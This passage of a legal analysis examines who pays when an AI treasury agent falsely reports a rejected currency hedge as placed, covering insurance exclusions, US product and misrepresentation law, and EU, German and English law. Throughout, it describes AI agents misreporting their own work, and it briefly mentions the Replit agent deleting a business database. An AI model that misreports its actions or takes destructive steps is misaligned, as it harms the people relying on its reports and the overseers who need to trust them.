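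The operator will also rely on the contract's merger clause. Salesforce's agreement, for instance, supersedes all earlier "proposals or representations". Such general wording usually defeats a claim that a salesperson's promise was part of the contract, but it does not normally bar a fraud claim in California or New York. A more specific clause can bar a fraud claim. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), New York's highest court rejected a buyer's fraud claim because the contract expressly said the buyer was not relying on the kind of statement it later sued over. A fund should therefore check whether the contract has it disclaim reliance on test results. If those results matter to the fund, it should have the operator put them in the order form.

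### Which insurance policies might respond

Most business liability policies cover claims that others bring against the policyholder, not the policyholder's own trading losses. But a fund and its manager are usually separate legal persons. If the fund claims the 2 million dollars from its manager, the manager's professional liability policy might cover the claim, because it alleges a mistake in professional work. Some policies for investment advisers also pay to correct a trading error before the client sues.

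Professional liability insurance is also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a 2026 article by Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, sorts some hypothetical mishaps by type of policy. An agent that sends a settlement offer to the wrong claimant is an E&O matter, and one that leaks its login details is a cyber matter. The missing hedge is also an E&O matter, because cyber policies mainly cover break-ins, lost data and sometimes outages, and here the system was running normally when it produced a false statement.

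The operator may also have E&O cover, but its insurer pays only what the operator legally owes. If the contract cap holds, the fund gets at most 120,000 dollars, even from a policy with a 5 million dollar limit. Proving fraud would lift the cap, but insurers commonly exclude deliberate fraud, and California law bars them from covering a policyholder's willful acts. A fund suing an operator with few assets may therefore prefer to prove gross negligence, which insurers are more likely to cover.

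Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims that a firm's leaders managed it badly or misled investors. It is the policy most likely to cover a suit over the letter.

### The new AI exclusions

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, since a policy may pay for an AI-related claim because nothing excludes it. The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber risk, which insurers first covered silently, then excluded, and later insured under separate policies.

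In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance (wording reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (chiefly wrongs such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work. All three define generative AI as a learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, which plainly includes a treasury agent.

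These widely discussed exclusions hardly affect the hedge case. A general liability policy covers physical damage to tangible property, which doesn't include a missed currency gain, so the fund would have had no claim under such a policy before 2026 either.

A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters far more. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes it as an "absolute" exclusion, introduced in 2025 for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It applies to any use or development of AI, to communications created with AI, and to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party produced with AI. Read literally, it would remove the manager's cover for the lost hedge and the investor letter, and the operator's cover for the agent it sells.

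It is unclear how many insurers will use such wording. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that she expected insurers to quickly adopt some form of AI exclusion in most lines of insurance. She also thought some would charge more for the risk instead of excluding it, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive. No leading case yet shows how courts will read the exclusions, and McMullin expects the first disputes to be over D&O and E&O policies. A manager who renewed in 2026 should check for new endorsements before assuming last year's cover still applies.

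### Specialist cover for AI errors

A few insurers explicitly cover AI errors. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. Under the basic version, the seller of an AI system guarantees a measurable level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the seller owes if the system falls short. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an earlier assessment.

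This design covers a gradual decline in accuracy better than a single expensive mistake. Suppose an agent made one false report per 1,000 orders when the insurer tested it, and the policy pays if the rate rises above five per 1,000. The fund places 400 orders in a year and receives one false report, about the missing hedge. The agent's error rate is then 2.5 per 1,000, so the policy pays nothing toward the fund's $2 million loss.

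A policy triggered by the loss itself would serve the fund better, but insurers find it hard to price. Li says this is because agents leave thin records of what they did and do not behave the same way each time. An operator that kept complete logs and automatically compared every report with the bank's reply would be easier to insure. The fund could ask the operator for those controls and for 2 million dollars of E&O cover with no AI exclusion. The fund would also have to get the contract cap raised to the same amount, or the operator's insurer would still owe only 120,000 dollars.

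## Can the deployer sue the developer in tort or product liability?

A deployer with a large loss has a reason to sue the developer, because the liability cap is in the operator's contract and the deployer usually has no contract with the developer. The claim would be in tort, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and includes product liability. In the hedge case, the claim would probably fail. A court might accept that the treasury agent is a product, but most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation covers such losses, but it fits the operator better than the developer, and the operator's cap normally applies to tort claims too.

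### Is an AI agent a product?

Under strict product liability, the fund would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Most states base this liability on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries of case law. The section covers physical harm that a defective and unreasonably dangerous product causes to its user or the user's property. The *Restatement* gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term.

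The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself in 2024. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service, which strict liability does not cover. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or information as products. But she held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, though not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it.

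This is one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January, before any appeals court could review it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Lawyers read the ruling differently. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents it as a real change, while Berbari and Laws stress that it covers functional design but not what the AI generates. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give claimants "false hope".

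Courts have not settled the question since. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. But the court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* would not extend product liability to such features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California courts should. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court is handling twelve cases against OpenAI together. In another suit, Google argued in May that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). In October, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still listed the choice between product and service as unsettled in the United States.

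If a court followed *Garcia*, the fund should complain about how the operator designed the treasury agent, rather than about the content of the agent's false sentence. It could describe the same event by alleging that the operator sold a reporting system that never compared its reports with the bank's replies.

Judge Conway also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, which matters more for a claim against a developer. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration caused the defect and the harm. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google supplied computing services adapted to the startup's needs. The judge thought these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

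A developer that only sells access to a general model would argue that it supplied a sound component and that the operator built the agent badly. That argument would be weaker for a developer that helped build the agent, as Anthropic did at Goldman Sachs.

### The mushroom book and the flight charts

American courts had to decide whether false information could be a defective product long before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by mushroom enthusiasts who became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. According to the study guide LSD.Law, the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check their accuracy. Judge Sneed, who wrote the opinion, worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

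In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), by contrast, the Second Circuit treated flight charts as products. An experienced airline pilot was flying his own small plane with a Jeppesen chart. The chart showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport that had only part of one, with no beam to guide a plane's descent. The plane hit a ridge, killing the pilot, his father and his six-year-old son. A jury awarded the pilot's estate 1.5 million dollars, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict. Judge Davis reasoned that the charts were products because Jeppesen mass-produced them and did not tailor them to individual pilots. He added that the company could insure against accidents and treat the cost as part of production.

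The chart in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) had correct numbers but a defective layout. It showed two views of the approach to Las Vegas at very different scales without making the difference obvious. In *Winter*, Judge Sneed distinguished the chart cases by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

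An agent's report on its own actions seems closer to the chart. "The hedge is in place" gives the state of an order, as a fuel gauge gives the level in a tank, and the manager is supposed to act on it directly. It contains no theory or opinion, so making a company pay when such a report is wrong would not discourage anyone from sharing ideas.

The operator sells the agent to many customers in much the same form, as Jeppesen sold everyone the same chart. The operator could answer that the agent wrote its report for one customer about one order, but that doesn't make the agent a service. A bathroom scale is a product even though it gives each user a different reading.

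The comparison doesn't help with every false account. If the agent invents an exchange rate or a summary of a central bank's policy, it is giving general information about the outside world, as the encyclopedia did. If it reports "Order submitted at 10:02" without mentioning that the order was rejected, the report is more like the Las Vegas chart, because it is misleading as a whole even though each detail is correct.

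### Losses of money alone

The hardest obstacle for the fund is the economic loss rule, which in its usual form prevents a claimant from using negligence or strict liability to recover a purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that companies that had chartered ships could not recover repair costs or lost income in tort when the ships' turbines damaged only themselves. Most states apply a similar rule to products on land.

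Judges give two main reasons. First, a business that buys a product can negotiate warranties and price or buy insurance, and a tort claim would undo that bargain. Second, financial losses spread much further than physical ones. A single missing hedge could hurt the fund, its investors, its lenders and firms that deal with them, and no developer could estimate that exposure in advance.

The rule excludes the 2 million dollar currency loss. But suppose a factory's maintenance agent reports that a pressure valve passed its test when nobody tested it, and the boiler then explodes. The false report is of the same kind, but the injured workers could sue for their injuries and the factory for its damaged machinery. A deleted database, as in the Replit incident, is a less clear case because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

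The economic loss rule was an issue in Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike for over 500 million dollars. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025), Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe was unpersuaded by Delta's arguments against applying the rule. She noted that both companies were "sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid it.

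She did allow claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* treats this as a substantial win for Delta, but the contract may still limit what the airline recovers. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. A deployer might make a similar argument if an agent secretly used the deployer's credentials for something the deployer had forbidden, but that argument would not help the fund with a hedge it had ordered and never received.

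The fund could point out that it never had a chance to bargain with the developer. The developer would reply that the fund could bargain with the operator, and the operator with the developer, so contracts could pass the losses along the chain.

Some states make exceptions for people outside a contract. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work had cost it business, even though the contractor's agreement was with the county. The court considered, among other things, whether the work was meant to affect the restaurant and how closely it was connected to the restaurant's loss. But in *Ott v. Alfa-Laval* (1995), a California appeals court refused to apply this exception to a milking-system maker because it had not designed the system for the dairy farmers who sued. A developer that sells a general-purpose model looks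 more like the milking-system maker, while one that built a treasury model specifically for this fund might look more like the contractor.

### Design defects and warnings

Even if the fund avoided the economic loss rule, it would have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bolt. That description does not fit a language model very well, because if the treasury agent misreports one order in 1,000, every copy will probably do so at about the same rate, so the problem is in the design.

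Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In a claim against the operator, the fund can propose an obvious alternative, an automatic comparison of each report with the bank's reply. Suppose the operator has 200 customers who each place 400 orders a year, and the average order is 5 million dollars. At one false report in 1,000, it will issue 80 false reports a year. If a tenth of them each cost a customer 4 percent of the order, or 200,000 dollars, the total loss is 1.6 million dollars a year. A check that costs 300,000 dollars a year and catches nearly all of those reports is clearly worth having.

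The fund would find it harder to propose an alternative design for the developer's model, because it would need to show that the developer could have trained a more truthful model at an acceptable cost. Gray Swan's wide range of cheating rates is helpful evidence, but a model that cheats less might also be slower, more expensive or worse at the task. The developer would also argue that a simple check outside the model would have caught the error and that the operator should have built it. In this case the developer seems to have the better argument.

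The outcome can depend on which state's law applies. In *Barker v. Lull* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule would help the fund, since the developer holds the records of how it trained the model.

The fund must also be specific about the defect it alleges. Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed parents' product claims against YouTube and TikTok in *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025) because, according to the law firm Dechert, they had not clearly identified the product or the defect. An allegation that "the AI lies" might fail for the same reason, and it would be much better to allege that "the status field displays the model's text and not the bank's reply."

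The deployer might not have to explain what happened inside the model. The Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. Drexel law professor Anat Lior similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may be able to infer fault without examining the underlying data. Reporting that an order succeeded after the bank had rejected it looks like a comparable failure.

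A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn about a risk. This claim is hard for the fund to make because makers generally don't have to warn about dangers that are obvious or widely known, and by late 2026 any professional buyer should know that AI agents sometimes make false reports. The fund must also show that it would have acted differently if warned. Judge Conway noted in *Garcia* that a claimant who knew the risk, or who never read the product's warning, cannot show that a missing or poor warning caused the harm.

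A more specific failure-to-warn claim has better prospects. A manager could not learn from "AI can make mistakes" that this agent reports rejected orders as filled three times in every hundred. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), a survey of earlier scholarship, Cole argued that sellers should tell purchasers about an AI system's limitations. If the operator knew that error rate and did not disclose it, the manager could plausibly say that it would have checked every trade had it known. The developer will usually have warned only the operator, and a court may find that enough if the developer could reasonably expect the operator to pass the warning on.

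A warning also does not excuse every bad design. If the operator could have built the check against the bank's reply at little cost, it should not escape liability just by telling customers to do the checking themselves.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Scholars disagree about whether product liability fits AI. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharkey and Gordon-Tapiero for the view that developers may be liable for defective design, which should give them a financial reason to build safer products. They also describe work on unjust enrichment, a doctrine that lets courts take away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense. That remedy would be worth little to the fund, because the operator's yearly fee was 120,000 dollars, its profit was smaller, and the developer received only part of the fee.

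Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while standards for reasonable safety practice are still developing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* reports that Cole preferred to regard AI systems as services and thought that treating them as products was "partially applicable at best". Cole also wanted sellers to disclose the systems' limitations.

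The supporters have a good case when an AI system injures someone who could not have inspected it or bargained over its terms. Their case is weaker for a fund manager, who could have done both. Even if their view prevailed, the fund would gain little, because the economic loss rule usually bars product liability claims for purely financial losses, whether or not the claimant can prove carelessness.

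### Negligent misrepresentation

Courts can also apply the law on false statements, such as defamation. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over false accusations allegedly made by its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Defamation law protects a person's reputation, so it would not help the fund, which complains that it believed a false statement about its own trade.

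The relevant tort is negligent misrepresentation. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies to anyone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. A supplier that did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information is liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably relied on it. The right to sue is limited to those the supplier meant to guide, or knew that its customer meant to guide, in that kind of transaction.

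The New York case *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922) shows who "supplies" information. A seller of beans hired public weighers, who certified the wrong weight, and the buyer overpaid. New York's highest court let the buyer recover from the weighers, although the seller had hired them, because they knew the buyer would rely on their certificate. The operator of the treasury agent is in much the same position, because it sent the manager a statement about a particular transaction and intended the manager to rely on it.

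The developer is more like the company that made the scales. Its model produced the words "in place", perhaps on its own servers, so the fund could argue that the developer supplied them too. But the developer did not choose to send this manager a report about this hedge, and probably none of its staff knew the order existed. If the developer runs the agent itself, it is also the operator, and this distinction disappears.

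A deployer that has no contract with the developer may still have a claim. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* describes a school district that found it had too little insurance after a school burned down, and sued the statistical bureau that had miscalculated the building's value. The bureau was valuing one identified building, so it could easily foresee who would use the figure. A developer whose model serves millions of users usually can't foresee this, though one that sells a template for closing a fund manager's books has a much clearer idea of who will use the output.

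Kolt warns that holding such specialized agents to a higher standard could lead large developers to sell only general models, which customers would then use for the same work. A developer that markets its model for finance should therefore be held to the higher standard even if it calls the model general.

The developer's own statements may also support a claim. If the developer carelessly prepared test results and gave them to the operator to show to fund managers, it supplied that information itself. A benchmark score on a public website would be weaker support because it is addressed to everyone.

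The fund may also be unable to sue the operator in tort. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020) excludes from tort liability negligent misrepresentations made while negotiating or performing a contract between the two parties. A false status report is almost always made in performing the operator's contract with the fund. In a state that follows this rule, the operator can argue that the fund has only a contract claim, while the developer argues that it owes the fund no duty because they have no contract. The rule makes sense where the customer negotiated its protection, but less sense for a small firm that had to accept standard terms.

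Illinois courts, by contrast, allow these claims for purely financial loss against businesses that supply information to guide others, but not where the information is incidental to a product or another service. An operator whose agent only researches currencies would probably be in the business of supplying information. The treasury agent also places trades, so its operator would argue that its reports are incidental. The fund could reply that nobody would hire an agent to place hedges without being told whether it had placed them.

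The last element is justified reliance. A court could easily find that the manager was not justified in relying on the agent for a $50 million hedge when a confirmation was available in minutes, especially if the contract required the manager to verify the agent's output. The manager has a stronger argument if the operator had advertised the agent as a replacement for manual checking.

### Comparative fault and the unchecked report

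Section 552A of the Restatement bars the whole claim if the reliance was careless, but many courts now reduce the damages instead. In *Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court applied comparative fault to a buyer that had relied on a property appraisal with the wrong zoning information. The difference between these approaches could be worth more than a million dollars to the fund.

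States also have different general rules for claimants who are partly at fault. The table applies three of these rules to the $2 million loss, assuming that the fund has a valid negligence claim and that no contract cap applies.

| Fund's share of fault | California, New York | Texas, Florida | Maryland, Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 million dollars | 1.8 million dollars | Nothing |
| 30% | 1.4 million dollars | 1.4 million dollars | Nothing |
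| 60% | 800,000 dollars | Nothing | Nothing |

California and New York reduce damages by the claimant's share of fault, however large that share is. Texas and Florida also reduce damages this way, but they bar a negligence claimant who was more than half to blame. Maryland and Virginia still follow the older rule that a negligence claim fails if the claimant's own carelessness contributed at all to the harm.

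The jury must also divide the remaining fault between the companies. Suppose it assigns 30 percent to the fund, 60 percent to the operator and 10 percent to the developer. In Florida, where each defendant normally pays only its own share, the developer would owe 200,000 dollars. The operator's share would be 1.2 million dollars, but the cap would reduce it to 120,000, so the fund would collect 320,000 dollars in total. In California, where negligent defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, the fund could collect the full 1.4 million dollars from the developer. The fund may therefore be able to recover the most from a developer with a small share of the fault, if the developer owed it a duty.

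*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that ordinary tort law gives juries too little help with this division. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take, so foreseeability does not show how to split the blame. The paper would rely mainly on the log of the interaction. It also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a rational planner keeps its plans consistent with its beliefs and takes the steps needed to reach its goals. Under this standard, an agent that receives a rejection should try another bank or admit failure, and the treasury agent did neither.

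The standard gives a jury something concrete to compare with the log, but it could make the developer responsible for mistakes in the operator's software. If that software had cut the bank's message from the text it passed to the model, the model could not have reported the rejection. The log would also show what the manager saw. If the bank's rejection was on the manager's dashboard for three weeks before the currency fell, the log would prove that the agent's report was false but would also increase the fund's share of the fault.

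## What do European and British law offer a misled deployer?

If the fund manager were in Frankfurt or London, it still could not recover its 2 million dollars under product liability law. The EU's product liability rules now cover software, but they compensate only people who are injured or lose private property or data. Contract law would help the manager more, because German and English courts can refuse to enforce a standard-form liability cap that most American courts would uphold.

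### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that first reach the market or enter use after December 9, 2026, so no court has decided a case under it yet. A directive from 1985 still governs older products.

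An operator that launched its treasury agent in 2025 could come under the new rules if it substantially modifies the agent, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Unless safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, but a routine update probably would not.

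The directive treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in *VI v KRONE* (2021) that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction.

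An operator would compare its agent's report to the horseradish column. The comparison is fairly good if the agent repeated a false fact from a website, but weak if the agent misreported its own work, because the claimant can then complain about how the software functions, for example that it didn't check the report against the bank's reply.

The fund's problems begin with Article 5, which gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. Article 6 then limits the kinds of damage that count:

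- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for work

The fund cannot claim, because it is a company and a missed currency gain is not on the list of compensable damage. A self-employed trader who lost the same money could not claim either, because the directive's preamble names pure economic loss as damage that does not trigger liability. The definition of a defect also fits poorly, since it concerns safety rather than fitness for use, and a treasury agent that misreports trades does not physically endanger anyone.

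In the earlier example, a boiler explodes after a maintenance agent falsely reports a valve test. The injured workers could claim under the directive, but the factory could not claim for damage to its machinery. American product liability law would usually allow the factory's claim.

### When an individual could claim

Suppose a woman asks a personal agent to copy her family photographs to a new drive. The copying fails halfway, but the agent reports that it is complete, so she erases the old drive. She could claim the cost of restoring the lost private data. If she can download the photographs again for free, she normally has no financial loss to claim. She could not claim for client files on the same drive, and Jason Lemkin could not have claimed for the business database that Replit's agent deleted.

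The operator might argue that she should have looked at the new drive first. A court may reduce or refuse her compensation for her own carelessness, but a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not make a defective product safe. The operator also cannot use its contract to cap or exclude this liability.

She could also sue the developer if a defect in its model made the agent defective, and she could recover her full loss from either company. The developer would escape liability if it proved that the fault was in the operator's design or instructions. A manufacturer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense looks weak for false reports by AI agents, given the tests that AISI and others have published.

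Her other advantage is access to evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may even have to compile new documents for the case. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Here the most useful document would be the operator's log of the copying.

She still has to prove the defect, her damage and the link between them. But under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the defendant failed to disclose evidence, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage, or the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent reporting a copy as complete after receiving an error message might also qualify.

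If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The fund gets none of this help. German civil courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but unlike American courts, they do not allow a broad search through an opponent's files. A German deployer that wants the operator's logs should therefore secure a right to them in the contract.

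Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, as the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National judges must interpret their existing law to match the directive as far as they can.

### The AI Act gives no right to damages

The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties on accuracy for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate, keep logs and allow human oversight, and must state their accuracy in the instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise it.

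These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover. The treasury agent would probably never be high-risk, because hedging a fund's currency risk is not a listed use. A bank's agent that falsely reported that it had verified a loan applicant's income would probably be high-risk.

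Even a clear breach would not entitle the deployer to compensation under the Act. In a ruling on Google's search summaries, the Munich court LG München I (2026) noted that the Act only lets people complain to the supervising authority, in addition to any remedies they have under other laws. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that a group of English lawyers also thinks the Act does not address private liability.

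In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap by helping claimants, including companies, to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

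Deployers like the fund probably lost little when the proposal was withdrawn. Its disclosure rule would not have covered a treasury agent that was not high-risk, and it would not have created a right to compensation for financial loss where national law had none.

### What national law leaves

German tort law is little help with financial losses. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not wealth in general. The fund would have to show that someone harmed it intentionally and immorally, or broke a law meant to protect people in its position. Lawyers disagree about whether the duties in the AI Act count as laws of this kind.

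A German contract claim is much stronger. Once the fund shows the operator breached the contract, the operator has to prove it was not at fault. German courts also review standard terms between businesses strictly, and generally refuse to enforce a clause that limits liability for gross negligence or one that caps liability for breach of an essential duty below the typical, foreseeable loss. A currency loss is the obvious result of a missing hedge, so the 120,000-dollar cap might well fail. These rules apply only if German law governs the contract, and courts would scrutinize the cap less if the parties had genuinely negotiated it.

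France is more open to a claim against the developer. Its Civil Code makes anyone whose fault causes damage liable for it, with no general exclusion of financial loss. An outsider to a contract can also sue if a breach of the contract harmed them, so the fund could rely on the developer's breach of its contract with the operator. But in July 2024 France's highest civil court held that the contract's limits on liability also bind such an outsider. If the operator pays the developer large fees, that limit may be high enough to cover the fund's loss. Finding a breach would be harder, because developers usually promise little.

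### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI Overview, the summary that appears above its search results. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary had sued. When someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It linked the publishers to unconnected companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

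Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It therefore attributed the statements to Google, which had chosen to offer the AI and alone could influence its algorithms. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

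Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

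That last point would help the fund, because it applies equally to a treasury agent. The court also thought Google could have compared the overview with the pages behind it, and an operator can even more easily compare a report with one message from a bank.

But the publishers were third parties whose reputation was at stake, and they had not relied on the summary. They won an interim injunction, which does not require proof of fault, but no damages. If a fund sued for its loss, fault would generally be at issue, and a German court could reduce the damages if the fund had been careless. The fund's contract would also probably contain the kind of warning that the overview lacked.

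The ruling may also be overturned. Google announced that it would appeal, according to the magazine Security Management. On June 1 a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements, because users understand that the content comes from other websites. This reasoning would help an operator whose agent had summarized a false article about a central bank, but it would help little with the statement "the hedge is in place", which did not come from another website.

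### Negligent misstatement in England

English law normally denies compensation for financial loss caused by carelessness alone, but it makes an exception for statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency asked about the finances of a client, Easipower, before committing money on its behalf. Easipower's bank, Heller, gave a favorable reference. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about 17,000 pounds. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility".

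Like the similar American tort, this rule fits the operator of the treasury agent well but the developer badly, because only the operator agreed to report to the fund. English law allows a tort claim alongside a contract claim unless the contract is inconsistent with the tort duty, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Henderson v Merrett* (1995). Some American states would allow the fund only the contract claim.

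The manager's failure to check could seriously weaken the fund's claim. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a Scottish appeal, a borrower's lawyer wrongly told a lender that the borrower was paying off its whole loan. The lender gave up its security without looking at its own file, which would have shown the mistake. The UK Supreme Court held that the lawyer owed the lender no duty of care, because a lender in that position could not reasonably rely on the other side's statement without checking. The fund has a better case than the lender did because the operator was working for it, but an unread confirmation from the bank would still count against it.

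If the operator made false claims to win the contract, the fund can sue under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. The operator must then prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said, which it could hardly do if its own tests contradicted the accuracy it advertised. This rule is easier for the fund than New York's.

English courts can also set aside an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard terms, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. *St Albans v ICL* (1996) closely resembles the hedge case. ICL's software gave a local council an inflated population figure, so the council set a local tax too low. The trial judge put the loss at about 1.3 million pounds, but ICL's contract capped its liability at 100,000 pounds. He held the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with 50 million pounds of insurance. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages but agreed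 that the cap was unreasonable.

Experienced businesses do not always win this argument. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap equal to the price of a failed software system because the two companies had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the deal. The Act's controls also do not apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. A fund in London that accepted a well-insured operator's standard terms would still have a reasonable chance of defeating a 6 percent cap.

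### The UK legal statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on July 7, 2026 about how English private law applies to harm from AI (date from Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026)). The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability* (2026)).

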